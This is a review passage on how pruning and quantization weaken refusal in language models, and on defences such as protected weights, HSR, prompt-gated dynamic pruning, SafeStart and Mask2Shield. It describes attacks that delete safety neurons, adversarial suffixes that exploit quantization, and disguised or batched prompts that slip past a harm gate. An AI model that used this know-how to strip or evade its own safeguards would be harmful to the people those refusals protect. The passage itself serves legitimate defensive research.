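The simplest way is to keep the weights with the highest refusal scores and prune the lowest-scoring of the rest. At a given sparsity, this takes no extra memory because the mask already records which weights are kept, but other weights must be deleted in their place. Researchers have tried three variations: pruning by refusal score alone, restoring deleted weights afterwards, and choosing the mask while the model runs. All three improved refusal in some tests, mostly by modest amounts.

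### Why pruning for utility can delete refusal

A pruning method usually scores weights by their effect on ordinary text and deletes the lowest-scoring ones. A weight that matters only when the model refuses has little such effect, so it is deleted early. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) attributes the problem to training, where alignment is a tiny part of the overall objective, so a score based on language modelling marks the weights behind refusal as redundant.

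The argument has a gap, because Wei and colleagues isolated safety-critical weights by set difference, which excludes only weights in the top few percent for utility. A safety-critical weight can therefore rank just below that cutoff, well above the bottom half, and a mask that deletes the bottom half would not remove it. The definition doesn't determine how many safety-critical weights are in that bottom half.

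Pruning can also damage other abilities more than refusal. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole blocks from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. Their safety score averages how often a model refuses unsafe prompts and how often it answers harmless ones. After correction for guessing, the pruned models kept only 29% to 64% of that score. But mathematics and function calling (writing correct commands for other software) fell to 7% of their original scores or less, and safety was on average the second least damaged of the six abilities tested.

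A better test of the argument changes only the text used to score the weights and keeps the model, method and sparsity the same. Chhabra and Khalili (2025) ran this test in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using Wanda at 50% sparsity. They scored the weights on either ordinary Alpaca instructions or refusals collected with Wei and colleagues' recipe, and tested each model on 100 harmful requests. The accuracy column shows the average accuracy on their five ordinary tasks.

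| Model | Scoring text | ASR, plain requests | ASR, decoding attack | ASR, adversarial suffixes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | unpruned | 16% | 27% | 9% | |
| | ordinary instructions | 17% | 32% | 24% | 61.2% |
| | refusals | 17% | 26% | 13% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | unpruned | 1% | 5% | 1% | |
| | ordinary instructions | 4% | 12% | 13% | 61.7% |
| | refusals | 1% | 8% | 4% | 61.4% |

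Under adversarial suffixes, scoring weights on refusals prevented about three quarters of the increase in attack success rate (ASR) in both models, with little loss of accuracy. Each difference is only about two standard errors, but they are in the same direction. This is decent evidence that a utility mask removes weights that refusal depends on, and that a different mask of the same size can keep many of them.

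Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss of safety to a shift in the refusal direction in the model's activations. Their results don't support this as an explanation for why one mask is safer than the other. The masks scored on refusals shifted the direction more (cosine similarity to the original of 0.35 against 0.54 in Llama-2, and 0.73 against 0.90 in Llama-3), yet they produced safer models.

### Protecting a set and pruning the rest

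Let *s* be the sparsity and *p* the protected fraction. All the deletions must come from the unprotected weights, so the share of those that must go is

share of the rest deleted = *s* / (1 − *p*)

Reaching 50% overall sparsity with 3% of weights protected requires pruning 0.50 / 0.97 = 51.5% of the unprotected weights. The protected fraction cannot exceed 1 − *s*, where *s* is the overall sparsity, because at that limit every unprotected weight has been pruned.

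Protection often displaces fewer weights than the formula suggests, because some protected weights would have survived pruning anyway. If utility scores were unrelated to refusal scores, pruning at 50% sparsity would have deleted half of the protected 3%. Protection would then keep that 1.5% of the model's weights and prune an equal number just above the old cutoff instead. If all the protected weights already ranked in the top half for utility, protection would not change the mask.

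In the four-weight row from earlier, magnitude pruning at 50% keeps 0.70 and −0.26 and deletes 0.12 and −0.04. If the last weight, −0.04, is critical for refusal, protecting it while keeping the sparsity at 50% means deleting −0.26 instead, so the mask becomes (1, 0, 0, 1).

Some hardware runs pruned models faster only if exactly two weights in every block of four are zero, a pattern called 2:4. At most two weights per block can then be protected, so if three are critical, pruning must delete one of them, however high its score. The table shows how often this would happen if critical weights were scattered at random.

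| Protected fraction | Share of the rest deleted at 50% sparsity | Blocks of four with more than two protected weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 51.5% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 55.6% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 83.3% | 18% |

Conflicts are rare when the protected fraction is small, though they would be more common if safety-critical weights were next to each other in a row. The 60% that Al Hakim and colleagues kept in 16-bit could not all be protected here, because pruning removes half the weights. It is therefore even more important for pruning than for quantization that refusal depends on a fairly small set of weights.

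SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones, so a protected weight can still change even though it isn't pruned. This doesn't happen with Wanda, which leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

### Deleting the weights that matter least for refusal

A developer can also skip the utility score and prune the weights with the lowest refusal scores first. The weights that matter most for refusal are then pruned last, without any separate protected set. Wei and colleagues tried this on the Llama-2 chat models. They scored the weights with SNIP or Wanda on the shortened refusals, removed the lowest-scoring ones, and compared the result with removing weights at random. They reported only pruned models whose average accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed above 0.5.

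Deleting only 10% of the weights at random pushed Llama-2-7B-chat below that limit and made it less safe. Deleting the weights that scored lowest for refusal left accuracy largely stable and slightly improved resistance to the decoding attack. Removing the output directions that mattered least for refusal had a similar effect. Results with adversarial suffixes varied more, perhaps because the suffixes had been tuned on the original model.

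A mask chosen only for refusal also preserves general ability, probably because many weights with high refusal scores matter for ordinary tasks too.

The lowest-scoring weights are unlikely to actively undermine safety, although Wei and colleagues suggest that they may. SNIP takes the absolute value of the estimated change in the loss, so a weight that worked strongly against refusal would score high and be kept. A low score means that deleting the weight hardly affects refusals in either direction. Some low-scoring weights may help the model write harmful answers, which the refusal data do not contain. Deleting them would weaken the model's ability to comply with harmful requests but would not strengthen refusal. It might also make the model worse at answering harmless requests with alarming wording.

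The improvement over the unpruned model was also small, and Chhabra and Khalili's results do not clearly replicate it. Their Llama-2 pruned with refusal-based scores did slightly better than the original under the decoding attack (26% against 27%) and slightly worse with suffixes (13% against 9%). Their Llama-3 did slightly worse on both. Scoring on refusals seems to be a good way to limit the safety lost in pruning, but it is doubtful that it makes a model safer than the original.

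The method in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* prunes the weights behind unsafe answers. It needs no gradients and works on quantized models. It is meant to make a model safer rather than smaller, so it complements a protected mask but does not replace one.

### Restoring deleted weights in critical attention heads

Hierarchical Safety Realignment (HSR) is a two-stage method that restores a few weights to an already pruned model. In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) designed it for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and applied it only to the language part.

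The software first ranks attention heads. It nearly switches off one head at a time by multiplying one of the head's matrices by a very small number, then measures how much the model's internal representation of harmful requests changes. The few heads that cause the largest changes when suppressed are the safety-critical ones.

Within those heads, the software scores every weight for both safety and utility, as set difference does, using Wanda, SparseGPT or SNIP. At 50% sparsity, pruning has kept the top 50% of weights for utility. HSR then restores

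(top *q*% for safety ∩ top *p*ₘₐₓ% for utility) − top 50% for utility

For LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, Li and colleagues used four heads, with *q* = 35 and *p*ₘₐₓ = 70. They restored a deleted weight only if it was in the top 35% for safety and ranked between 50% and 70% for utility.

The upper limit on the utility rank is a strange choice because it leaves unprotected the weights that matter for refusal and little else, which are the main reason to protect weights at all. Even the weight with the highest safety score in its row is still pruned if it falls 80% of the way down the utility ranking. Li and colleagues included the limit to avoid harming utility, but removing it gave LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral a slightly lower ASR than limits of 55%, 60% or 70% (15.3% against about 16%), with utility almost unchanged.

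The tests covered six models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda. The attack success rate (ASR) is averaged over two sets of harmful requests with images, one of 500 and one of 468. A Llama Guard model judged the answers. The last column gives the number of weights restored per million pruned.

| Model | ASR, unpruned | ASR, pruned | ASR, after HSR | Share of the increase removed | Restored per million deleted |
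|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 27% | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 35% | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 104% | 39 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 37% | 180 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 15% | 80 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 17% | 6.5 |

If pruning deletes about 3 billion weights from Qwen2.5-VL, restoring two per million puts back only about 6,000. Restoring them removed about a quarter of the damage, which would make them far more important than the typical deleted weight. Li and colleagues conclude that a small subset of weights plays a disproportionate part in safety.

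That conclusion needs a control that restores the same number of randomly chosen weights, which the paper lacks. In the nearest comparison, Li and colleagues restored every deleted weight in the critical heads, which for Qwen2.5-VL was 650 times as many as HSR restored. Harmful answers on the set of 500 requests fell from 56 to 47, compared with 45 under HSR. They take the difference as a sign that some weights in those heads harm safety, but it is only two requests. On this evidence, restoring whole heads works about as well as HSR and is much simpler. It would also take little extra space, since the restored weights are about 0.13% of those deleted.

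The complete recovery of LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral is less impressive because it comes from the best of four values of *q* that Li and colleagues report on the same benchmarks. At *q* = 50, the method removed 54% of the increase in ASR, leaving it at 16.0%. Pruning had also raised this model's ASR by only about three points.

Some of the gain may come from repairing general ability. At 60% sparsity, restoring weights in Qwen2-VL raised its average utility score from 48.2 to 63.4, while its ASR fell only from 27.1% to 25.6%. The restored weights evidently included some that were very important for ordinary tasks. But utility hardly changed in Qwen2.5-VL at 50% sparsity, so repairing general ability can't explain every improvement.

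The pruning method mattered more than the repair. Qwen2.5-VL pruned with SparseGPT had an ASR of 3.1% before any restoration, compared with 11.0% for Wanda and HSR together, and its utility was only 1.3 points lower. HSR reduced the ASR to 2.7% with SparseGPT and from 6.4% to 4.2% with SNIP. A developer who cares about refusal should probably compare pruning methods before trying to repair a pruned model.

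Li and colleagues also tried HSR with the 2:4 pattern, where it removed about 21% of the increase in ASR in both Qwen models. But HSR as they describe it only adds weights, and a block with two kept weights and one restored weight no longer fits the pattern the hardware needs. The software could delete one of the other two weights, which would reduce utility somewhat. It could also store the restored weights in a separate list, as SpQR does with its outliers, which would add little overhead for a few thousand weights.

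The evidence that HSR helps text-only models is weak. HSR reduced harmful answers from 6 to 4 out of 100 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23 to 19 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0 and 4 before pruning. Differences this small could easily be chance, and accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell by about one point in both models.

Chhabra and Khalili's repair does not pick out individual weights at all. It strengthens the refusal direction of the unpruned model, **r**, in the matrices of one layer that write to the model's main stream of activations:

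*W*new = *W* + α **r****r**ᵀ*W*

Here α is 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the matrix. For the Llama-2 pruned on ordinary instructions, this cut the success rate of adversarial suffixes by 41%, from 24% to about 14%. For the corresponding Llama-3, it cut the rate by about 17%. Accuracy barely changed.

The added term is nonzero almost everywhere, so it fills in the deleted weights and the layer is no longer sparse. Chhabra and Khalili list this as a drawback, but a small one. The two affected matrices hold about 1% of the weights in Llama-2-7B's blocks, so overall sparsity would fall from 50% to about 49.5%. The term is the product of one column and one row, and storing these separately avoids even that loss. This takes about 23,000 numbers and leaves the pruned matrices unchanged.

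### Choosing the mask while the model runs

A fixed mask has to work for every prompt. A dynamic method instead keeps all the weights in memory and selects which ones to use as text comes in, so it saves computation but not storage.

*Probe Pruning* (Le, Diao and colleagues, 2025) uses the incoming text to choose which channels to drop, because fixed masks depend heavily on the calibration text used to score channels. When an earlier method removed 40% of Llama-2-7B's channels, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 18.5 with calibration text from Wikipedia and 38.9 with calibration text from the general web. At each block, Probe Pruning first runs only the tokens with the largest activations through the first part of the block. It combines the results with stored averages from calibration text to score the channels, drops the lowest-scoring ones, and runs the full input through the remaining channels.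 A probe using 5% of the samples and half of their tokens takes about 1.5% of the unpruned model's computation.

That procedure includes no step to preserve refusal. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) presents Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (AAPP), which adds a gate that checks for harmful prompts and keeps some channels from being pruned when it finds one.

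The gate compares patterns of activity. For each channel, the software stores its average energy (the sum of its squared activations) on harmful prompts and on benign ones. It converts each set of energies to shares that add up to 1, and does the same with the probe of the new prompt. Call the new prompt's shares *p*, the harmful pattern *q*ₕ and the benign pattern *q*ᵦ. The software then calculates two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are smaller when two patterns are more alike:

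KL_harm = Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*ₕ)

KL_safe = Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*ᵦ)

Suppose a layer has only two channels, with a harmful pattern of (0.7, 0.3) and a benign pattern of (0.3, 0.7). A new prompt with the pattern (0.6, 0.4) has a KL_harm of 0.02 and a KL_safe of 0.19. The prompt is much closer to the harmful pattern, so the gate should fire.

With 1,000 channels and 30% pruning, the model keeps 700 channels whether or not the gate fires. When the gate fires, AAPP reserves 300 of the 700 places for the channels with the most energy on harmful prompts and fills the other 400 by the usual score. It must therefore delete 300 of the 700 unreserved channels, or 43%. When the gate does not fire, AAPP reserves nothing and keeps the 700 highest scorers.

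AAPP reserves channels that have high energy on harmful prompts, which is a loose test of whether a channel matters for refusal. Many of these channels will be active on all text, and AAPP does not subtract their activity on benign prompts. Patel and colleagues reason that the reserved set includes the refusal circuitry. It probably does, along with many other channels, and the ordinary pruning score would have kept many of the reserved channels anyway.

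On WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that includes disguised harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-chat at 30% pruning refused at a rate of 0.57 with AAPP, 0.38 with plain Probe Pruning and 0.32 with random pruning. The paper's abstract cites the 50% relative gain over plain Probe Pruning, which is 19 percentage points. This was the largest gain among the three models, and Gemma-3-12B's was 13%. The pruning skipped the first six and last three layers, so the models as a whole lost less than 30%.

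Patel and colleagues also measured how closely each pruned model's decisions to refuse or answer matched those of the unpruned model. Here their text and their table disagree. These are the figures for Llama-2-7B-chat at 30% pruning, where false acceptance means answering a prompt that the model should refuse:

| Measure | Probe Pruning, text | Probe Pruning, table | AAPP, text | AAPP, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
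| Accuracy | 0.575 | 0.624 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| F1 | 0.585 | 0.645 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| False acceptance rate | 0.353 | 0.313 | 0.216 | 0.254 |

AAPP reduces false acceptance by about 14 points according to the text, but by about 6 according to the table. In the table, false acceptance for Qwen2.5-14B falls from 0.169 to 0.092.

A more serious problem is that the gate's formula contradicts a figure caption. In the paper's text, the gate fires when KL_harm − KL_safe is at or above a threshold. If the threshold is positive, this condition holds for prompts that resemble benign ones. In the two-channel example, the difference is −0.17 for a prompt that looks harmful, so the gate would stay shut. In the caption, the gate fires when the prompt is closer to the harmful pattern, which makes more sense. The formula is probably a misprint, but the sign is worth checking before reproducing the method.

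AAPP also kept toxicity lower. The average toxicity of Llama-2's answers peaked at 0.044 with plain Probe Pruning but stayed near the unpruned model's 0.0075 with AAPP. However, the scoring tool rates abusive language, so polite instructions for committing fraud would still score low.

The experiments lack a control version of AAPP that reserves 300 channels chosen by their energy on general text. The comparison with random pruning shows only that pruning at random is worse. Part of AAPP's advantage could therefore come from stabilizing the mask with stored averages, regardless of which prompts produced them.

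### When the gate misses a harmful prompt

If the gate fails to detect a harmful prompt, AAPP reserves no channels and the model falls back to plain Probe Pruning, with its lower refusal rate. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss unsafe inputs but say that conservative gating reduces the risk. They do not report how often the gate detects harmful prompts, although the overall result depends on it. For example, if the gate detects half of them and the model refuses the rest at the plain rate of 0.38, an overall refusal rate of 0.57 implies a rate of 0.76 on the detected prompts.

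The prompts that the gate misses are unlikely to be a random half. A disguised request works by resembling a harmless one, and the same disguise may get it past both the gate and the model's own refusal. Protection would then be missing on the prompts the model is least likely to refuse.

Batching could also cause the gate to miss harmful prompts. Probe Pruning chooses one mask for a whole batch, and Patel and colleagues used batches of 20 prompts. If the gate pools activity across the batch, one harmful prompt among 19 benign ones contributes only about a twentieth of the pattern, and the gate may not detect it. A server could run the gate on each prompt separately, but then prompts in the same batch would need different masks, which GPUs handle less efficiently.

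A false alarm does much less harm than a miss, because a benign prompt that triggers the gate still gets 700 channels, only slightly less suited to it. This is a reason to make the gate trigger easily, or to remove it and keep the reserved channels for every prompt.

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) works without detection in a related setting. Mixture-of-experts models use only a few experts per token, and some servers run even fewer to save time, which amounts to pruning during inference. Keeping about two thirds of the usual experts raised the attack success rate on three of nine models, by 6.6 to 18.4 points, when the prompt told the model not to refuse. MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points, so an ordinary quality check would have missed the problem.

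Most of the damage occurred while the model processed the prompt and generated its first tokens. SafeStart therefore runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switches to the reduced number. With this method, ASR changed by between −0.6 and +1.3 points on the same three models, and at least 85% of the gain in decoding speed remained at batch sizes of 8 and 32. On 889 requests not used in the design, ASR rose by 0.6 to 2.6 points with SafeStart, compared with 5.8 to 21.4 points without it.

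Every request is treated the same way, so an attacker has no gate to fool, but a prompt that dictates the opening words of the answer can delay the decision until after the protected tokens. The same schedule might suit Probe Pruning, which could leave the model unpruned until the answer has begun. Nobody seems to have tried this with channel pruning, and it would save little on long prompts with short answers. The schedule also can't help a developer who needs a smaller file, because all the experts stay in memory.

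That developer could also make refusal less dependent on a few weights before pruning. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gradually remove safety-critical neurons while fine-tuning a model, and use preference optimization to rebuild refusal in what remains. Across four models, this made refusal much harder to destroy by deleting neurons, and cut the success of some attacks by up to 90%. They were defending against an attacker who deletes those neurons on purpose. Pruning for utility is less targeted, so a model trained this way might keep refusing after it without a protected mask, though the method requires a fine-tuning run.

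## Does protection hold across prompts, languages and attacks?

In the one study that checked, protecting weights chosen using English requests also raised the share of safe answers in Korean and Arabic. However, the largest gains came partly from fewer garbled answers, and they raised the share of safe answers far above that of the 16-bit original, which preserving weights cannot explain. Nobody seems to have tested a model with exempted weights against adversarial suffixes, adaptive jailbreaks or pressure over several turns.

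### AdvBench as source and test

If a method is tested on the same list of requests used to score the weights, a good result may show only that the method works on that list. Wei and colleagues used separate AdvBench requests for scoring and testing, but both sets consist of short, blunt English commands. Different weights may matter for refusing harmful requests phrased as polite questions.

Chen and colleagues measured attack success on AdvBench for three of their four quantization methods and also took their ten harmful fine-tuning examples from it. If those ten stayed in the test, they could add at most about 2 points to the attack success rate (ASR), since AdvBench has 520 requests. The style that the examples share with the other requests could add more. This overlap affects their survey of quantization methods more than their exemption experiment, because the scores in that experiment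 may have come from ordinary instructions.

Critical Weight Protection separates scoring data from test data most cleanly. Al Hakim and colleagues used AdvBench for scoring but not for testing, so any benefit on their benchmarks had to carry over to new requests. All their scoring text was in English, so Korean and Arabic requests are a much harder test of transfer.

Nobody has reported varying the harmful requests used to score weights and then measuring refusal. Li, Su and colleagues found that different harmful datasets select quite different weights, but they compared only the selections. To test the effect on refusal directly, researchers could protect the weights chosen using AdvBench in one copy of a model and those chosen using a different list in another, then try both copies on both lists. If each copy refused best on the list used to choose its protected weights, the protection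 would be specific to the scoring data.

### The MultiJail results

Al Hakim and colleagues gave the model MultiJail's 315 harmful requests in each language, without any jailbreak. The table shows the share of answers that the Gemini judge labelled safe, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 16-bit | 92.9% | 50.9% | 57.1% |
| | AWQ | 93.7% | 45.3% | 56.0% |
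| | Protected | 92.5% | 54.5% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16-bit | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| | AWQ | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| | Protected | 90.3% | 66.1% | 89.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16-bit | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| | AWQ | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| | Protected | 88.6% | 90.1% | 89.1% |

In all six combinations of model and non-English language, AWQ lowered the share of safe answers, and the protected model had a higher share than both AWQ and the 16-bit original. Llama's gains are far too large to be due to chance.

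The protected Llama and the protected Qwen have the same Arabic score, 89.101%, or 842 of 945 answers. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, so the figures need checking.

### Refusal or readable text?

A model can have a low share of safe answers because it complied with harmful requests (unsafe) or because it wrote nonsense (invalid). The paper's appendix reports these separately for the 16-bit and ordinary quantized models, but not for the protected ones. For a protected model, the unsafe share could therefore be anything up to 100% minus the safe share.

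| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, 16-bit | 15.2% | 26.3% | 58.1% |
| Korean, AWQ | 9.6% | 22.4% | 67.6% |
| Korean, protected | 66.1% | at most 33.9% | at most 33.9% |
| Arabic, 16-bit | 31.9% | 21.4% | 46.0% |
| Arabic, AWQ | 24.7% | 11.1% | 63.8% |
| Arabic, protected | 89.1% | at most 10.9% | at most 10.9% |

AWQ made Llama give fewer unsafe answers in both languages. Llama's safe answers also fell, because more of its output was invalid, meaning garbled or irrelevant. GPTQ had a similar effect in Arabic, where safe answers fell by 16.5 points, unsafe ones fell by 6.1 and invalid ones rose by 22.8. The paper's largest drops in safety outside English therefore come from lost fluency. Unsafe answers did increase in some cases, but by smaller amounts. AWQ raised Gemma's in Korean by 4.1 points, and GPTQ raised Qwen's by about 3 points in each language.

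Much of Llama's improvement under protection must also come from fewer garbled answers. In Korean, 67.6% of the AWQ model's answers were invalid, compared with at most 33.9% of the protected model's. That drop of at least 33.7 points equals about 60% of the 56-point gain in safe answers. In Arabic, the drop in invalid answers equals at least 82% of the gain.

This doesn't rule out better refusal. Among the 16-bit model's readable Korean answers, 37% were safe:

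15.2 / (15.2 + 26.3) ≈ 0.37

For the protected model, the share of safe answers among valid ones is at least 66%, because excluding invalid answers can only raise it. In Arabic, this share rose from 60% to at least 89%. More frequent refusal might explain the reduced garbling, since a model with weak Korean may manage a one-sentence refusal but lose coherence in a long harmful answer.

It could equally be over-refusal. The judge's instructions count any refusal as safe, and every MultiJail request is harmful, so a model that refused everything in Korean would score 100%. The AlpacaEval results can't rule this out, because that test is in English. Testing a few hundred harmless requests in Korean and Arabic, some with alarming wording, would show whether the protected Llama had become better at recognizing harmful requests or just refused more often. It would also help to check which language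 it refuses in, because the judge would probably accept an English refusal as safe even if the user couldn't read it.

A difference in set-up is plausible too. The 16-bit Llama and its five ordinary quantized versions all gave invalid answers to between 58% and 72% of the Korean requests. The protected model gave at most 34%, although it simply mixes exact weights with AWQ's rounded ones. The Korean runs were also strangely unstable. For the 16-bit model, the share of invalid answers had a standard deviation of 13.2 points across three seeds. If only the random sampling of answers differed, the standard deviation would be at most about

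√(0.58 × 0.42 / 315) ≈ 2.8 points

so something else probably changed between runs. If it also differed between the protected model and the others, it could explain part of the jump.

Results for the other two models are little help in choosing between these explanations. Gemma's gains over AWQ are so small that they could come entirely from fewer invalid answers. For Qwen, unsafe answers must have fallen by at least 1.5 points in Korean and 1.8 in Arabic, a small improvement in refusal. The judge has already labelled the protected models' answers, so publishing the unsafe and invalid shares would take almost no work.

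### How English scores could protect Korean

The scoring rule may accidentally keep weights for other languages in 16-bit. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko mention research that ties particular languages to a small number of neurons. A weight used only for Korean would have almost no gradient on English text, whether harmful or ordinary, so it would score near zero, like an inert weight, and rank above the weights that matter mainly for general ability in English.

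Keeping 60% of the weights in 16-bit could preserve many of those that matter for Korean. The protected model might then recover the fluency it lost under AWQ, though not exceed that of the original model.

If this is right, the benefit in other languages should disappear as the protected fraction shrinks, because weights with scores near zero would be among the first to lose protection. Al Hakim and colleagues tested smaller fractions only in English. A developer who needs refusal to work in Korean could more simply add Korean requests to both sets of scoring data.

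### Attacks nobody has tried

Both direct studies attacked their protected models by varying the sampling settings, without changing the wording of the request, and the results were mixed. Al Hakim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test advanced or adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker adjusts the prompt to the model's defences. They also did not test adversarial suffixes or conversations that work towards a harmful request over several turns. Chen and colleagues used the two-turn conversations in MT-Bench, but these measure helpfulness.

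Exempted weights keep their original values for every prompt, so an attacker cannot turn the protection off by disguising a request, as might happen with the prompt gate in dynamic pruning. But exemption aims only to preserve the original model's refusals. A jailbreak that works on the 16-bit model will probably work on the protected model too, so the fair measure is how much worse the protected model does than the 16-bit model under the same attack.

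Wei and colleagues' deletion experiments showed that adversarial suffixes can expose damage to refusal that plain requests do not reveal. A protected model with such damage might still score well on Do-Not-Answer.

The closest test from 2026 used an ordinary quantized model with no exempted weights. Agnihotri and colleagues searched for a single suffix that would make a 4-bit Qwen3-4B comply while the 16-bit version still refused. They optimized it on 24 requests and tried it on 426 others:

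| Harmful compliance on new requests | No suffix | With suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 35.9% | 32.6% |
| 4-bit | 44.1% | 46.2% |
| Gap | 8.2 points | 13.6 points |

The effect was modest, and most of the wider gap came from the 16-bit model refusing more often. A keyword search gave a far more alarming result, with the 4-bit model complying with 80% of requests, but many of those answers contained nothing harmful after an agreeable opening, which was all the search had rewarded.

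In a sample of 64 requests, adding the suffix made the 16-bit model open 33 answers with a refusal, up from 14. It made the 4-bit model open 37 answers with "Sure", up from 2. The same text can therefore push two versions of a model in opposite directions. A proper test of a protected model would use a suffix tuned on that model rather than on the 16-bit original. The search took three hours on four GPUs, so compute is not a major obstacle.

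### Protecting a weak point

A more basic objection is that exemption leaves refusal as dependent on a small set of weights as before. Keeping those weights in 16-bit protects them from rounding, but deleting them later can still remove most of the model's refusals. The compressed file also shows where they are, because it records which weights are 16-bit. This matters little in practice, since anyone with the full-precision model can compute the scores in minutes, and a record covering 60% of the weights would barely narrow the search.

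Two defences from 2026 instead train the model to refuse without its usual safety neurons (whole units, not single weights), so that refusal depends on more of the network.

*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) switches off the neurons most associated with harmful requests whenever the model trains on such a request, so the model has to learn to refuse using the remaining neurons. On harmless requests, all neurons stay on and the model learns to match the answers of a frozen copy of the original model. After training, all neurons stay on for every request.

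Mask2Shield was then tested on ten models by finding the safety neurons afresh in each trained model and deleting them. Depending on the model, this attack succeeded on 80 to 279 of 313 harmful requests without the defence and 1 to 44 with it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the number of successes fell from 261 to 1. Ordinary preference training did better on Gemma-7B, where the attack succeeded 23 times, compared with 30 for Mask2Shield.

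Ying and colleagues also ran the kind of control that the exemption studies lack. On three models, they switched off the same number of random neurons during training, and the attack then succeeded 103 to 217 times, compared with 2 to 7 times for the chosen neurons. So the choice of neurons matters for this defence. When they left out the training on harmless requests, the attack almost always failed, but 27% to 73% of answers to mathematics questions contained refusal phrases, a problem that safety scores alone would not have shown.

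The full method also lowered Gemma-7B's accuracy on a mathematics test from 33.2% to 26.5%, though several Qwen and Llama models improved. Ying and colleagues did not test jailbreak prompts.

ABS-Align, the staged-removal method of Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, also restores all the safety neurons at the end of training. The table shows results before and after. The deletion column gives the average harmfulness, from 0 to 1, of the worst answer to each request over five rounds of deletion. The next column gives the average attack success rate over ten ways of rewriting a request, such as role-play, slang or false claims of expert approval.

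| Model | Neuron deletion | Rewritten requests | Harmless requests refused, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 42% → 13% | 2 → 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 48% → 18% | 5 → 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 53% → 33% | 4 → 4 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 69% → 27% | 3 → 1 |

Tripling the number of deletion rounds raised the harmfulness scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. On Gemma-2-2B, the score was 0.50 when random neurons were removed during training and 0.52 when none were, so most of the protection against deletion came from removing safety neurons rather than random ones.

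It is less clear why the models resisted rewritten requests better. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report no such comparison for those attacks, and the extra safety training alone could account for much of the gain. They also left out the attacks that use other languages. The low over-refusal figures come from 100 prompts in the XSTest benchmark, but the training data included 150 other prompts from the same benchmark, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would on unfamiliar requests.

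Neither defence is meant to stop an attacker who retrains the model, which limits their value for openly released weights. Even a little ordinary fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals, and anyone who can delete neurons can usually fine-tune the model too.

### Training, exemption or both

The strongest argument for exemption is that it needs no training. Someone compressing another company's model can compute scores from a few hundred examples and use them to choose which weights to leave untouched. Both training-based defences alter the model, so its existing capabilities need retesting. They also need more memory during training, because a frozen copy of the original has to run alongside the model.

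Training a small model takes modest compute, though. Most of the Mask2Shield runs used 600 pairs of requests and finished within an hour on one GPU. The trained model takes no more memory than the original and can have every weight at 4 bits, while exempting 60% of the weights nearly triples the size of a 4-bit model. This favours training if a developer will distribute many copies and the model still refuses after rounding, but neither paper tested whether it does.

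A developer could also do both, but the two approaches partly work against each other. Exemption is cheap only if refusal depends heavily on a few weights, and the training is meant to reduce that dependence. Suppose rounding a protected weight would do 36 times as much damage to refusal as rounding any other. By the earlier formula, protecting 20% of the weights would then prevent 90% of the damage. If training reduced the ratio to 9, the same protection would prevent

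(9 × 0.2) / (9 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 69%

Total damage might still be lower, because errors spread over many weights partly cancel and the model would have other ways to refuse. An experiment could quantize four versions of one model to 4 bits and compare them: one with training, one with exemption, one with both and one with neither. In the combined version, training would have to come first, because it changes the weights and therefore their scores.
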